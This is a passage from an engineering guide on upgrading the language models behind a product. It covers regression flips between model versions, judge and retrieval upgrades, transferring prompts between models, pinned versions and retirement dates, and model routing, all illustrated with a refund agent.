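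P(new version wrong | old version right)

Suppose the old version fails on 5% of requests and the new one on 4%. The new version may have fixed 3% of requests and broken another 2%. At 20,000 requests a month, 400 customers would then have a problem that the old version would have avoided.

Some flips happen by chance, so the shop should run the old version twice as a control, as in metamorphic testing, and investigate only the flips beyond that background rate.

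Sheng and Lu removed this randomness by always choosing the most likely token. They studied five updates of small open-weight models. On one programming benchmark, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems that the old version had solved, a substantial loss given that the old versions had solved only 43 to 125. They also looked for a signal that would predict these failures. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code, but no signal was best across all the updates.

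Current commercial models show similar losses. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the overall index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about code, because it left out key facts more often. A company using GPT-6.1 Sol to answer staff questions about its software would have been worse off after upgrading.

The same caution applies to upgrading a judge. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used the same two prompts with older and newer models to grade how relevant passages were to search queries. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but misgraded 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had graded correctly. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt and raised it from 39.0%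 to 45.1% with the other. The shop should always upgrade its judge and its agent separately, so that it can tell which one changed the measured failure rate.

Upgrading another component can also cause flips, but many of them never reach the customer. *RAGFlip* (2026) compared search programs that supply documents to a model, one old and three newer. When a newer program lost the relevant passages for a query, the model's answer went from right to wrong only 15–21% of the time. In most of the other cases, the model's answer had already been wrong. This is a good reason to test upgrades inside the whole product. Where the old answer had been right, however, losing the passages nearly always made it wrong.

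### Moving the prompt to the new model

The shop's engineers have spent months adjusting the prompt to the old model, which gives that model an advantage in any comparison. Instructions that helped the old model may also make the new one perform worse.

Studies give mixed results on whether prompts optimised for one model also help others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested automatically optimised prompts on other models. Performance improved in 31 of 49 pairs of models, worsened in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt that helped its own model most made five other models worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving optimised prompts between models lowered accuracy on a language-reasoning benchmark by 1.4% on average. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that optimised prompts usually helped other models, but less than they helped the model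 they were optimised for.

Worked examples can transfer better between models. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened sets of examples usually still worked on other models. Those from one small model achieved 96.7% accuracy on average across five others, but the set from Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five. Model size didn't predict which sets would transfer.

The shop should therefore test each candidate with both the current prompt and a prompt adapted to that candidate, and give every candidate about the same amount of tuning. The engineers need to keep the tuning cases separate from the final test cases, or the final test will overstate the performance of the model they worked on longest. They should also avoid rewriting the prompt after each new error. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that such edits can quickly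 overwrite instructions the prompt depends on, and proposes using successful cases as well as errors to guide changes. For the refund agent, the engineers would need to test the approval rule and the instructions for failed refunds after every edit.

### Pinned versions and retirement dates

A provider may offer both a general model name, which can point to a newer version at any time, and a pinned version, which the provider commits not to replace. A product that has to meet set limits should use a pinned version where one exists. Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) reports that Google's May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the March release on some tests, and that a further update in June fixed the losses. A team that took each update automatically would have had the weaker version for weeks.

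Pinning doesn't freeze the servers or the software that runs the model, so the shop still needs its hourly checks and live monitoring. Pinning also only postpones an upgrade, because providers eventually retire old versions. Successors can arrive quickly, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought out a successor to GPT-6 Sol within a week. A newer release doesn't always mean the old one will soon be retired. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* labels that model deprecated and reports that the firm has tested it less often since GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The label is the testing firm's own and gives no retirement date, so the shop has to get that date from the provider.

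The team can then plan backwards from the retirement date. If replay, prompt changes and a small pilot take six weeks, the team should start at least three months before that date, to leave time for a second candidate if the first breaks a limit. With an open-weight model, the shop can keep a copy of the weights and run the old version for as long as it likes, but it then has to maintain the servers or pay someone else to do it.

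### Products that route between models

Some products choose a model separately for each request. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, for example, divides coding work between Anthropic and OpenAI models. Artificial Analysis reports that Fusion scored two points below Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and cost half as much per task.

What looks like a single model can also route some requests to another model. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2 with a "default fallback", meaning that another model may handle some requests. Fable's results on the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model, according to OpenAI's note in Newsroom America. Such a score may describe Fable accurately, but customers get the other model's behaviour when their requests go to the fallback.

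The failure rate of a routed product is

Σ (share of requests sent to model i) × (failure rate of model i on those requests)

The team can't fill in this formula with each model's failure rate on all requests, because the router sends different kinds of requests to different models. Suppose model B, when tested on all conversations, makes false claims in 0.2% of them, all among the hardest tenth. If the router sends B only that tenth, B's failure rate is 2%. The shop therefore has to test the router and its models together as one candidate, and record in each trace which model wrote each reply.

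A router can also make an upgrade safer by sending risky cases back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this idea only as a proof of concept. Their signals require access to the models' internal probabilities or activations, and some require running both versions on the same request. The shop could use a simpler rule if the new model passes every test except the one for failed refund calls. The harness would send conversations with a refund error to the old model and everything else to the new one. This works only until the provider retires the old version, so the engineers still have to fix how the new agent handles failed refunds before then.
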